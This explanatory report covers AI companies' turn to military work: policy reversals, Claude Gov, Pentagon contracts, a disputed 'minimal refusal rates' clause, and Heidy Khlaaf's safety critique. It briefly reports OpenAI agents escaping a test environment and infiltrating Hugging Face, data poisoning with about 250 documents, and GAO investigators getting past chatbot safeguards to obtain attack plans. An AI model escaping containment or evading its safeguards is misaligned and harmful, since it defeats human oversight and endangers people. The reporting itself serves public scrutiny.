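# Hayden Field's reporting on AI labs' military and national security work

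## Field's work, and the bans on military use that OpenAI and Google dropped

Hayden Field is a New York journalist who covers artificial intelligence companies. The Verge (2025), a technology news site, hired her as its senior AI reporter in June 2025. She previously covered AI for CNBC, and HR Brew's *Hayden Field* page lists an earlier job at the newsletter Tech Brew. By 2026 she had covered AI for six years, according to SABEW, an association of business journalists. Her stories on military work rest on different kinds of evidence. Some report announcements, which readers can check against the original. Some are interviews, where the claims are the guest's. Others rely on unnamed sources, so readers have to trust her and her editors unless documents come out later.

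The companies she follows sell large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and sort through documents. Two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google, once published rules that barred the use of their technology for some or all military work. OpenAI dropped its ban in January 2024, and Google followed in February 2025. Field's later account of the industry's turn to defence work begins with OpenAI's change.

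### What can limit military use of a model

A developer's published rules, a military's purchase contract, and the law can each prohibit a particular military use of a model.

A usage policy is a company's published rules on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, covers everyone who submits inputs to its products, from people using its app to businesses that reach its Claude models through a cloud provider. The company that writes a policy also enforces it, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) warns that customers who break the rules may lose access. The company can also change the rules without asking anyone, and OpenAI's changelog has thirteen entries since February 2021. OpenAI later criticised other labs for relying on usage policies as their main safeguard, in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, its defence of a 2026 military deal.

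How the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) buys AI determines whether a vendor's usage policy binds it. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, explains the purchasing routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the contract starts from the vendor's standard terms, which include the usage policy. An agency that orders through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing body, gets the terms that body negotiated. The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction", a flexible agreement for research and prototypes that falls outside the main federal purchasing rules. No terms carry over by default in these agreements, so the two sides write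 their own. The Pentagon used this type of agreement with four AI companies in 2025.

A contract can therefore keep the published policy, tighten it or set it aside. If a developer accepts a clause allowing any lawful use, with no exceptions, it gives up the right to forbid anything the law permits. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that contracts bind only the parties who sign them, and that a contractor who objects to some use may wait months or years for the dispute to end, by which time the use has already happened.

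Laws such as the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act constrain the US government whether or not a vendor's contract mentions them. But the law also lets armies build weapons and fight wars, so a company that forbids only illegal use rules out fairly little of what armies do.

### Project Maven and Google's 2018 principles

Google wrote its rules under pressure from its own staff. It had supplied software for identifying objects in images to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The employees' letter opened with the belief that "Google should not be in the business of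 war", as quoted by Tiku and De Vynck (2025) in The Washington Post's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. It published its AI principles within days, as Associated Press' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported at the time.

In the principles, Google set out seven objectives and then listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

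- technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm";
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance tools that break "internationally accepted norms", whether they collect the information or only use it;
- anything whose purpose runs against widely accepted principles of human rights and international law.

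Google's list was narrower than its reputation suggests. Only the weapons item came close to a firm ban, and it depended on a technology's principal purpose, so it didn't cover general tools that an army found useful. Google promised to avoid only surveillance that violated international norms, not all surveillance. The item on overall harm let Google proceed despite a material risk if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

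Pichai also left Google free to keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. By 2021 the company was bidding for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a large Pentagon cloud contract, according to Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*.

Google's principles governed what the company itself would build and deploy, so they were not strictly a usage policy. Separate product terms set out what customers could do. OpenAI's ban, by contrast, was a rule for customers.

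### OpenAI's change of January 2024

OpenAI's rule was also much blunter. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Read literally, the second example excluded every military customer, including an army's payroll office.

OpenAI removed the phrase when it rewrote the whole page. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* first reported the change. The new version told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. Weapons work was therefore still banned for everyone, including the Pentagon, but other work was no longer banned just because the customer was a military. OpenAI did not announce this. In its changelog, it described the update as making the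 policies "clearer" and adding "service-specific guidance", without mentioning the military.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first explained the change to The Intercept by saying that the company wanted universal principles that people could remember and apply, and that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue national security uses that fitted its mission, and cited cybersecurity tools it planned to create with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* published a fuller statement from OpenAI. The DARPA work was meant to help secure open-source software on which critical infrastructure depends, and OpenAI said the old word "military" had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. The statement said OpenAI still prohibited using its technology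 to harm people, develop weapons, conduct communications surveillance, injure others or destroy property.

These explanations conflict. A rewrite done only for readability would not need to settle whether DARPA could be a partner. The second explanation is more believable, and it amounts to a concession that the substance changed. By 14 January, four days after the ban was removed, OpenAI was telling Engadget that it was already working with DARPA, so the collaboration had very probably begun while the ban was still in place. If defensive cybersecurity had been the only difficulty, OpenAI could have solved it with a one-line exception, but it removed the whole prohibited category.

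Critics objected to what the narrower wording left open. Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the old text plainly disallowed military use, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Since weapons development and warfare are often lawful, she thought the difference mattered for safety, because language models make things up and carry biases, and such errors in war could kill civilians. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, argued that a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control, and that a company is being "disingenuous" if it supports that system while claiming to stay out of weapons. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found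 the language vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it.

Felix replied that OpenAI disallowed any use of its technology, "including by the military", to develop weapons, injure others or destroy property. That answers a critic who feared OpenAI had permitted weapons work, but not Suchman, whose complaint concerned work just short of weapons. When The Intercept asked whether the harm rule covered all military use, Felix declined to say.

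It is hard to tell how much the old ban had restrained anyone. The Intercept asked in 2023 whether OpenAI would enforce it and got no commitment. Custom versions of ChatGPT on OpenAI's site suggested that US service members were already using the tool for paperwork. The Intercept also acknowledged that nothing OpenAI then sold could plausibly kill someone directly, though a model could write code or process purchase orders for people whose job is to kill. Deleting the ban in January 2024 probably had little practical effect, but it removed an obstacle to future deals. By that October, Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reported that OpenAI was seeking out military uses it had forbidden a year before.

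OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits the development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones. It also prohibits use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI had replaced its ban on military customers with case-by-case approval, and the policy does not state the criteria.

### Google's change of February 2025

Google deleted its list of banned AI uses on 4 February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported the deletion for Bloomberg in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, using screenshots of the old page. Tiku and De Vynck reported it for The Washington Post, using an Internet Archive copy that showed the list still in place on 30 January. Other outlets disagreed about who was first. TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* credited Bloomberg, while Engadget credited the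 Post. Bloomberg Law's version, *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025), is time-stamped 9 p.m. UTC that day, but without a time for the Post's story, it is unclear which came first. Jess Weatherbed covered the deletion for The Verge, where Field did not yet work, and also credited the Post.

Google removed all four commitments, including the one on international law and human rights, though it reused the wording of that one elsewhere as a general standard. The company gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis, head of its research lab Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. *Responsible AI* does not mention deleting anything, and describes "updating" the principles around what it calls three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

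Hassabis and Manyika argue that AI, once a niche research topic, is now a general-purpose technology on which countless organisations build. They add that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies have published their own frameworks, so there are now common standards. They also point out that countries are competing for leadership in AI. They believe that democracies should lead, and conclude that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other aims, "supports national security".

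That last step is a reason to cooperate with governments, but not by itself a reason to drop the weapons commitment, because the 2018 principles already allowed Google to work with militaries on many other things. The point about general-purpose technology is even weaker, since the words "principal purpose" had exempted general tools from the start. Hassabis and Manyika needed to argue that democracies should have Google's help with weapons in particular, and they did not. The post was also something of a personal reversal for Hassabis. Weatherbed, in *Google scraps promise not to develop AI weapons*, recalled a 2015 interview in which he said that the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google kept its technology out of military and surveillance applications.

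Google kept some limits. Hassabis and Manyika promised that its work would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that the company would assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh" potential risks. It would also consider whether a job needed custom development or only widely available technology. Google's product terms still forbade illegal use. The company also committed on its principles page to "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and testing against harmful outcomes.

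Most of this, including the balancing test, was already in the 2018 document. Google removed the part that applied regardless of the balance between benefits and risks. Before the change, an employee who objected to a weapons project could point to a sentence that the project violated, but afterwards they would have to argue that Google had weighed the benefits and risks wrongly, or that the project violated international law, which does not forbid weapons as such.

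Former Google employees criticized the deletion. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that it erased the work of many people at the company, and that Google would now probably work on "deploying technology directly that can kill people". Tracy Pizzo Frey, who had spent five years putting the principles into practice at Google's cloud business, wrote "The last bastion is gone" in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Google drops AI weapons ban*. Amnesty International warned of mass surveillance and of drones built for semi-automated strikes in *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025). Human Rights Watch also objected in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), but described the old rule as covering any AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, which is broader than what Google had promised.

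Google did not really engage with any of them. It sent reporters the blog post, and its spokesperson declined to answer the Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance. A year later Google (2026) still described its work as guided by the revised principles, which it said it had updated to reflect its latest understanding of the technology's opportunities and risks. Part of Mitchell's prediction has come true. Google signed a Pentagon prototype agreement in July 2025 and a follow-up for classified networks in 2026, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Neither agreement is evidence that a Google model has directly killed anyone.

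### Field's account of the shift

Field gave her own account of this history later in 2025, when she guest-hosted Decoder, The Verge's interview podcast, and interviewed Khlaaf. AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money* includes the text of her introduction. She starts with OpenAI removing "military and warfare" in 2024 from what she calls its "terms of service", though the phrase was in its usage policies. She then covers OpenAI's deal with the weapons maker Anduril, OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract, Anthropic's defence work, and finally Amazon, Google and Microsoft. She calls all of this "this major shift in the AI industry". The first link she gave listeners is to a story about OpenAI "softening its stance".

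Fortune (2024) had described the same pattern in November 2024. It noted that Meta and OpenAI had both prohibited military work with their models and that Anthropic had built Claude to be "harmless", but that all three were now pursuing such work. Fortune overstated the change at OpenAI, writing that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had removed any commitment to such restrictions from the usage policy, which still included the rule against weapons.

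January 2024 is a better starting point for OpenAI and the newer labs than for the technology industry as a whole. One venture capitalist told Fortune that the avoidance of defence work had begun to fade about two years earlier, with an essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google was seeking Pentagon cloud business in 2021. Field partly acknowledges this history when she says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have "long worked with the government". Her introduction leaves out Google's deleted commitments, an unfortunate omission because Google had made them in response to a staff revolt and kept them on its website for more than six years. The sequence does fit her account, though. When Google dropped the commitments, Weatherbed observed that the change brought it closer to its competitors OpenAI and Meta, which already permitted some military use.

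## OpenAI's Anduril partnership, Claude Gov and the 2025 Pentagon contracts

After the January 2024 policy change, the next event in Field's account is OpenAI's partnership with Anduril Industries, which makes weapons and military software. The companies announced it on 4 December 2024 without giving financial terms, as Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* noted. Field, who had not yet joined The Verge, described the deal in her own post as part of a "broader" and "controversial" trend. Gaby Del Valle wrote The Verge's story about the deal.

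### Drone defence and the ban on weapons

A counter-drone system detects aircraft, identifies which are threats, and helps soldiers stop them, for example by jamming a drone's radio link or shooting it down. Identifying threats is hard because the crew has to interpret a lot of data in little time. Anduril already had a software platform called Lattice for combining such data, and the Pentagon was trying it out in the Pacific and the Middle East.

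The companies wanted OpenAI's models to help operators judge threats faster. In their press release, reprinted in full in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, they said they would explore how the models could "rapidly synthesize time-sensitive data", reduce operators' workload and give them a better picture of the situation. The models would train on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and counter-drone operations. This meant adapting a model to a battlefield task, which went well beyond selling an army access to ChatGPT. But the companies committed to little beyond exploring the idea, and the press release names no customer or delivery date. Defense One suggested that the partnership might be connected to Anduril's new $100 million Pentagon contract for organising battlefield data, but OpenAI did not immediately answer its questions.

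OpenAI's usage policy still barred customers from developing or using weapons, and in January the company had said that it also prohibited using its technology to destroy property. An attacking drone is property, and a system that shoots it down is a weapon in the ordinary sense. In the press release, which does not mention the policy, Altman said the partnership would help ensure OpenAI's technology "protects U.S. military personnel", and the companies promised "robust oversight" without saying who would provide it.

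That left readers to infer OpenAI's reasoning. Presumably the system was acceptable because it would protect people, its targets would mostly be unmanned, and the model would inform human operators and not fire anything itself. If the rule was meant to prevent harm to people, this is a decent argument that the project respected its purpose. Better identification might even stop a crew from shooting down a friendly aircraft.

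The project is harder to reconcile with the rule's wording, which made no exception for defensive weapons. The companies also counted "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats facing allied forces, although they said the work would focus on drones. A model that identifies hostile objects for an operator plays a large part in the decision to fire. Suchman had objected to this kind of support for command and control when OpenAI rewrote its policy.

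### Claude Gov

Anthropic had made a similar deal a month before OpenAI, partnering with Palantir, a data-analysis company, to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*. On 5 June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that handle classified information. The announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), lists strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment as possible uses. Anthropic said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already had the models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cited an unnamed person familiar with the models, who said they could run in top-secret environments.

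The Verge covered the launch in *Anthropic launches new Claude service for military and intelligence use*. A copy of the article on another site has no byline, so it is uncertain whether Field wrote it. The article relies mostly on what Anthropic and OpenAI had published, which makes it easy to check. It also reports that Anthropic did not confirm how long agencies had been using the models and declined to give user numbers or examples.

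The Verge wrote in its opening paragraph that the models have "looser guardrails for government use". Anthropic made the narrower claim, quoted later in the article, that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". According to The Verge, Anthropic trains the consumer version of Claude to flag and avoid such material. That caution makes sense for the public, since a classified document pasted into a consumer chatbot may well be a leak, but it makes the model nearly useless to an analyst with a security clearance whose job is to read such documents.

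The Verge's phrase is defensible, because a refusal is a guardrail and Anthropic had weakened one for these customers. But someone who read only the first paragraph could think that Anthropic had relaxed all its limits, which the announcement doesn't support. Nothing in it suggests, for instance, that Claude Gov would be more willing to help design a weapon.

Anthropic also said that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". This offers limited reassurance, because two models can behave differently in the same tests and the announcement gives no results. Without refusal rates for Claude Gov and ordinary Claude on the same requests, outsiders cannot tell how far the change extends.

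### Anthropic's exceptions to its usage policy

In 2024, about a year before Claude Gov, Anthropic put two Claude 3 models on Amazon's cloud marketplaces for government customers. Anthropic said it had written contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". These exceptions allowed "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of possible military action.

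All other restrictions in the usage policy stayed in force, and Anthropic specifically named those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations. The exception covered only foreign intelligence, so an agency could not rely on it to analyse Americans' data in bulk.

Anthropic chose mild examples, such as early warning, which it described as "opening a window for diplomacy". But analysis that shows where another country's forces are moving can also help someone plan a strike on them. Although the ban on weapons use still applied, Anthropic did not say at what point an analyst's question becomes part of an attack. The "operational support" it later advertised for Claude Gov falls in the same unclear area.

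Anthropic could also change the terms for each customer. The post *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* quotes the company's promise to "tailor use restrictions to the mission and legal authorities of a government entity". The Verge also quoted this promise, along with Anthropic's stated aim of balancing beneficial uses against potential harms. An agency's limits might therefore differ from the published policy, and the public might not know.

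In 2024 Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in its system for matching safeguards to a model's potential dangers. The Claude Gov announcement a year later does not give a level, so it is unclear whether this limit still applied.

### ChatGPT Gov and the 90,000 users

The Verge called Claude Gov Anthropic's answer to ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI launched in January 2025, but the two products overlap less than that implies. ChatGPT Gov is a version of OpenAI's chatbot for government agencies in general, while Anthropic restricts Claude Gov to agencies working in classified environments. ChatGPT Gov still had military customers. OpenAI named the Space Force and the Air Force Research Lab as its first, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*.

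At the launch of ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI said that more than 90,000 government employees had used its technology over the previous year. That was before ChatGPT Gov existed, so the figure is not a count of the product's users. It also includes state and local government staff, and the tasks that OpenAI listed were office work such as translation, summaries, policy memos and code. The figure shows that OpenAI's tools were popular in government, but it shows almost nothing about national security work. Anthropic refused to give a comparable figure, so the two companies can't be ranked on this measure.

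### Four contracts worth up to $200 million each

By the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had direct agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept dates the original agreements to July 2025, although the Pentagon had announced OpenAI's in June. Anthropic announced its own on 14 July. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the US military, awarded the agreements.

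Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement, with a $200 million ceiling, to develop advanced AI capabilities for national security. It expected to use Claude Gov and its business product, Claude for Enterprise. All four contracts were "other transactions", so a vendor's usage policy applied only if the two sides wrote it into the contract.

A ceiling is the most the government can pay under a contract. The government commits money in stages as it orders work, and may stop well short of the limit. The four agreements could therefore cost up to $800 million in total, but their announcement did not mean the companies had received close to that amount. The $200 million figure Field gave for OpenAI's contract when she introduced her Decoder episode was the ceiling.

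It is hard to find out how much the Pentagon has actually paid. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked for nine notable AI firms in the last fiscal year, and noted that their contract ceilings were much higher. That total covers all the firms' defence work, so it can't be used to estimate spending on these four agreements. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*, explains that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's main public record of its spending. Poulson also reports that the Trump administration has begun to phase out anonymous access to a second procurement database.

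### What the contract records added

The companies and the Pentagon said little in 2025 about what the work would involve. In September 2026, The Intercept published more details from over 400 pages of contract records. It had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government had blacked out large parts of the records.

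The stated aim of the contracts was to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ran from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The terms also went well beyond supplying software. All four companies agreed to:

- give the Pentagon access to their best language models and feedback on its plans for adopting AI;
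- brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading;
- send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations;
- forecast the risks of upcoming models.

In return, the companies could receive military test data, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for future AI use. Google had the additional duties of teaching seminars on responsible AI and briefing the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified settings.

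The 2025 coverage of Claude Gov and ChatGPT Gov presented the labs mainly as vendors competing for government customers, but under the contracts they were also advising the customer on how to use what they sold. Their advice makes sense because a developer often knows a model's weaknesses better than anyone else. But a company with more to sell has an interest in the advice it gives, and Khlaaf told The Intercept that letting labs report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

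Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI and military conflict, went further, telling The Intercept that company engineers were working closely with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing", and that the labs had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" long before they proclaimed red lines on autonomous weapons. The contract language that The Intercept quotes supports only part of this. It mentions refining models to address challenges "in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". An autonomous system could be a fully autonomous weapon or a self-driving supply vehicle. The passages the government withheld may specify which kind.

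The Pentagon later expanded the agreements, and the government redacted its descriptions of the added work. A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated at the height of the renegotiation that Anthropic walked away from, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. OpenAI has presented its security-cleared staff as a safeguard, but the amendment describes the engineers' job as helping government employees set up and use the system. The engineers could also serve as a safeguard, but the section headed "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out.

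The Intercept found no oversight section in the records on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that the two companies accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on the records. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company's tools support legitimate national security work, including cyber defence, and block uses that cross its red lines. Evans also said the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

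### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported for The Intercept that a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003 called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI disputed this document outright, but a separate document signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day.

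Such a clause would go much further than what Anthropic had advertised. Claude Gov refuses less when it handles classified information, but this request, as far as the redacted text shows, was not limited to classified information. A model that refuses can stop a forbidden use as it happens, while a company relying on a contract has to find out about the violation and then enforce its rights, which is difficult on a classified network. With refusals at a minimum, OpenAI would have to depend more on its contract and its other technical safeguards.

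Evans said that OpenAI "has never agreed" to such language. By this account, P00003 was an early draft from the Pentagon, OpenAI rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon removed it before the two sides signed. 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), a Chinese news report, also says that Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss denied that the phrase appears in any current contract between the Pentagon and OpenAI.

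Biddle had good reasons to doubt that the document was a draft. The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts, and none of the records it received were marked as drafts. When asked, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that P00003 was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the released records had been mixed up with the executed contract.

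Evans denied that OpenAI had ever accepted the phrase, but Bliss's denial would still be true if OpenAI had accepted it on 6 February and a later amendment had removed it. The Intercept sued OpenAI over copyright in 2024 and disclosed the suit in its coverage, but the evidence for a signed clause comes from government records and a government lawyer's first answer.

Evans's reply does confirm the main point of Biddle's story, that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. It is still unclear whether OpenAI agreed. The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the version of P00003 that it says both sides signed.

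## Field's interview with Heidy Khlaaf on safety in military AI

On 25 September 2025, Field guest-hosted a 43-minute episode of Decoder with Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. Khlaaf had worked at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021 on safety and risk assessment for Codex, its coding tool. They discussed how a language model can answer every request and still get the answers wrong.

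In her introduction, Field said that companies that had "previously seemed to champion safety and ethics" were now selling military technology. She wanted Khlaaf to explain what motivated the shift and why Khlaaf thought, in Field's words, that leading companies were "far too cavalier" about using generative AI where the risks are high. Field also wanted to know what the military push means for "bad actors" seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a danger the companies say increasingly worries them.

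A machine-generated summary of the episode suggests that the conversation moved from poisoned training data to procurement standards, and turned to the meaning of "safety" after half an hour. The summary lists no segment on the case for military adoption, though it could easily have missed one. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) had set out the argument in detail five months before the episode, and Khlaaf extended it in broadcast interviews in 2026.

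### How much risk is tolerable

Safety engineers, who work on systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, can't call anything safe until someone has decided how much harm is acceptable. Khlaaf and West take their method from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the numerical analysis of risk. It defines risk tolerance as the amount of risk a society will accept, and a risk threshold as the level above which someone must act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk of everyday life, and a design target at least a thousand times lower.

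Engineers then look for what could go wrong in one use of the system and gather evidence that it stays below the threshold. They present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific setting. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a particular aircraft design, and there is no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West want militaries to assess each use of a general-purpose AI model separately in the same way.

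Starr thought that engineers should estimate risks and let public institutions decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision and justify it by pointing to a race with China. Their April 2025 account now puts too much blame on the companies. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's own AI strategy of January 2026 required the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release.

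### A worked example

Khlaaf and West illustrate thresholds with Safety Integrity Levels, which grade a protective system by the chance that it fails when needed.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

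Suppose a tool is used only to catch schools and hospitals on lists of proposed targets. During a campaign, 200 such sites get onto the lists, and the responsible authority will tolerate one missed site in every ten campaigns, or 0.1 per campaign. The highest acceptable failure rate is then 0.1 ÷ 200 = 0.0005, or 0.05%, so the tool has to meet level 3. A tool that failed 10% of the time would miss 20 sites per campaign, 200 times the limit.

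If a system passes *n* independent, realistic tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that a tool meets a 0.05% threshold would therefore take about 6,000 tests without a failure. A computer could run them quickly, but someone would first have to assemble 6,000 realistic cases with known answers. Developers also update generative models often, and each update could make the old results obsolete.

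The 200 sites and the tolerated miss rate are invented, and a different job would need a different limit. Khlaaf points out that a model's mistake in an email doesn't kill anyone.

### What AI companies mean by "safety"

Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means using the vocabulary of safety engineering for weaker practices. The companies often use "safety" to mean alignment, which is steering a model towards human intentions, or to mean testing it for dangerous capabilities. But an aligned model can still misidentify a school as a barracks.

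Khlaaf and West read Google DeepMind's safety framework as using a safety case to help set a target, whereas engineers use one to show that a system meets a target already set. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity, it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI companies use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, and a commander can't learn from that how often the model will misread an intercepted message.

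This is a strong criticism of any military buyer who treats a lab's safety report as proof that a model is fit for a task. Khlaaf is less convincing when she dismisses the labs' concerns as hypothetical. According to AI Now Institute's list of press coverage, hundreds of OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and infiltrated the AI platform Hugging Face. Khlaaf blamed a task with "poor parameters" and disputed that the AI had acted without human control. Even if her explanation is right, a system caused harm because it pursued its task in a way its operators had not intended. Alignment researchers study that problem, and a safety engineer would also call it a hazard.

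### Errors and tampered data

Militaries mostly use language models in decision support systems, which combine sources such as satellite images and intercepted messages and then recommend actions, including targets. These systems contribute to the kill chain, the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Mistakes can build up across these steps. If three steps are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, all three will be right only 73% of the time.

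In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), Khlaaf described a language model that the Israeli military used to translate intercepted Arabic. The model confused "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list, though someone caught the error. Khlaaf and West also described an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate the number of civilians near a target. It missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. If both faults affected one strike, the military could choose the wrong person and underestimate how many others would die.

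Khlaaf responds to the usual assurance that a human approves every strike by saying that people tend to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. In Amanpour and Company's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), she said the US military hopes to select 1,000 targets an hour with Maven, the targeting system that grew out of the drone-footage project Google left, and claims that 20 people could replace 2,000. If those 20 divided the checking equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

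Commercial models are also open to tampering, because developers train them largely on public web pages and an adversary can publish such pages. Khlaaf told Amanpour and Company in March 2026 that Anthropic had acknowledged that about 250 documents can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Poisoning the training data therefore looks easy, but this doesn't show that an enemy could make a model misidentify a chosen target, which is probably much harder. Khlaaf worries that militaries build on commercial models without vetting the data and suppliers behind them the way they would for other equipment. Khlaaf and West quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

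### Chemical, biological and nuclear misuse

Khlaaf has said publicly that companies pay too much attention to weapons of mass destruction, a subject Field raised. She told Amanpour and Company that Anthropic had built its safety framework around these weapons, but that a company whose models inform military decisions should worry much more about targeting accuracy.

But investigators can test for misuse, and they have found evidence that it is possible. In November 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) described a test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress. The safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop GAO investigators from developing detailed attack plans. In June 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had called the weaponization of models concerning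 (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

The GAO's result also supports Khlaaf and West's point that the safeguards companies develop through red-teaming are brittle. Companies have good reason to test for misuse, but Khlaaf is right that a good result on those tests can't replace a test of targeting accuracy, because a model that refuses to help a terrorist may still be bad at reading drone footage.

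### The case for military adoption

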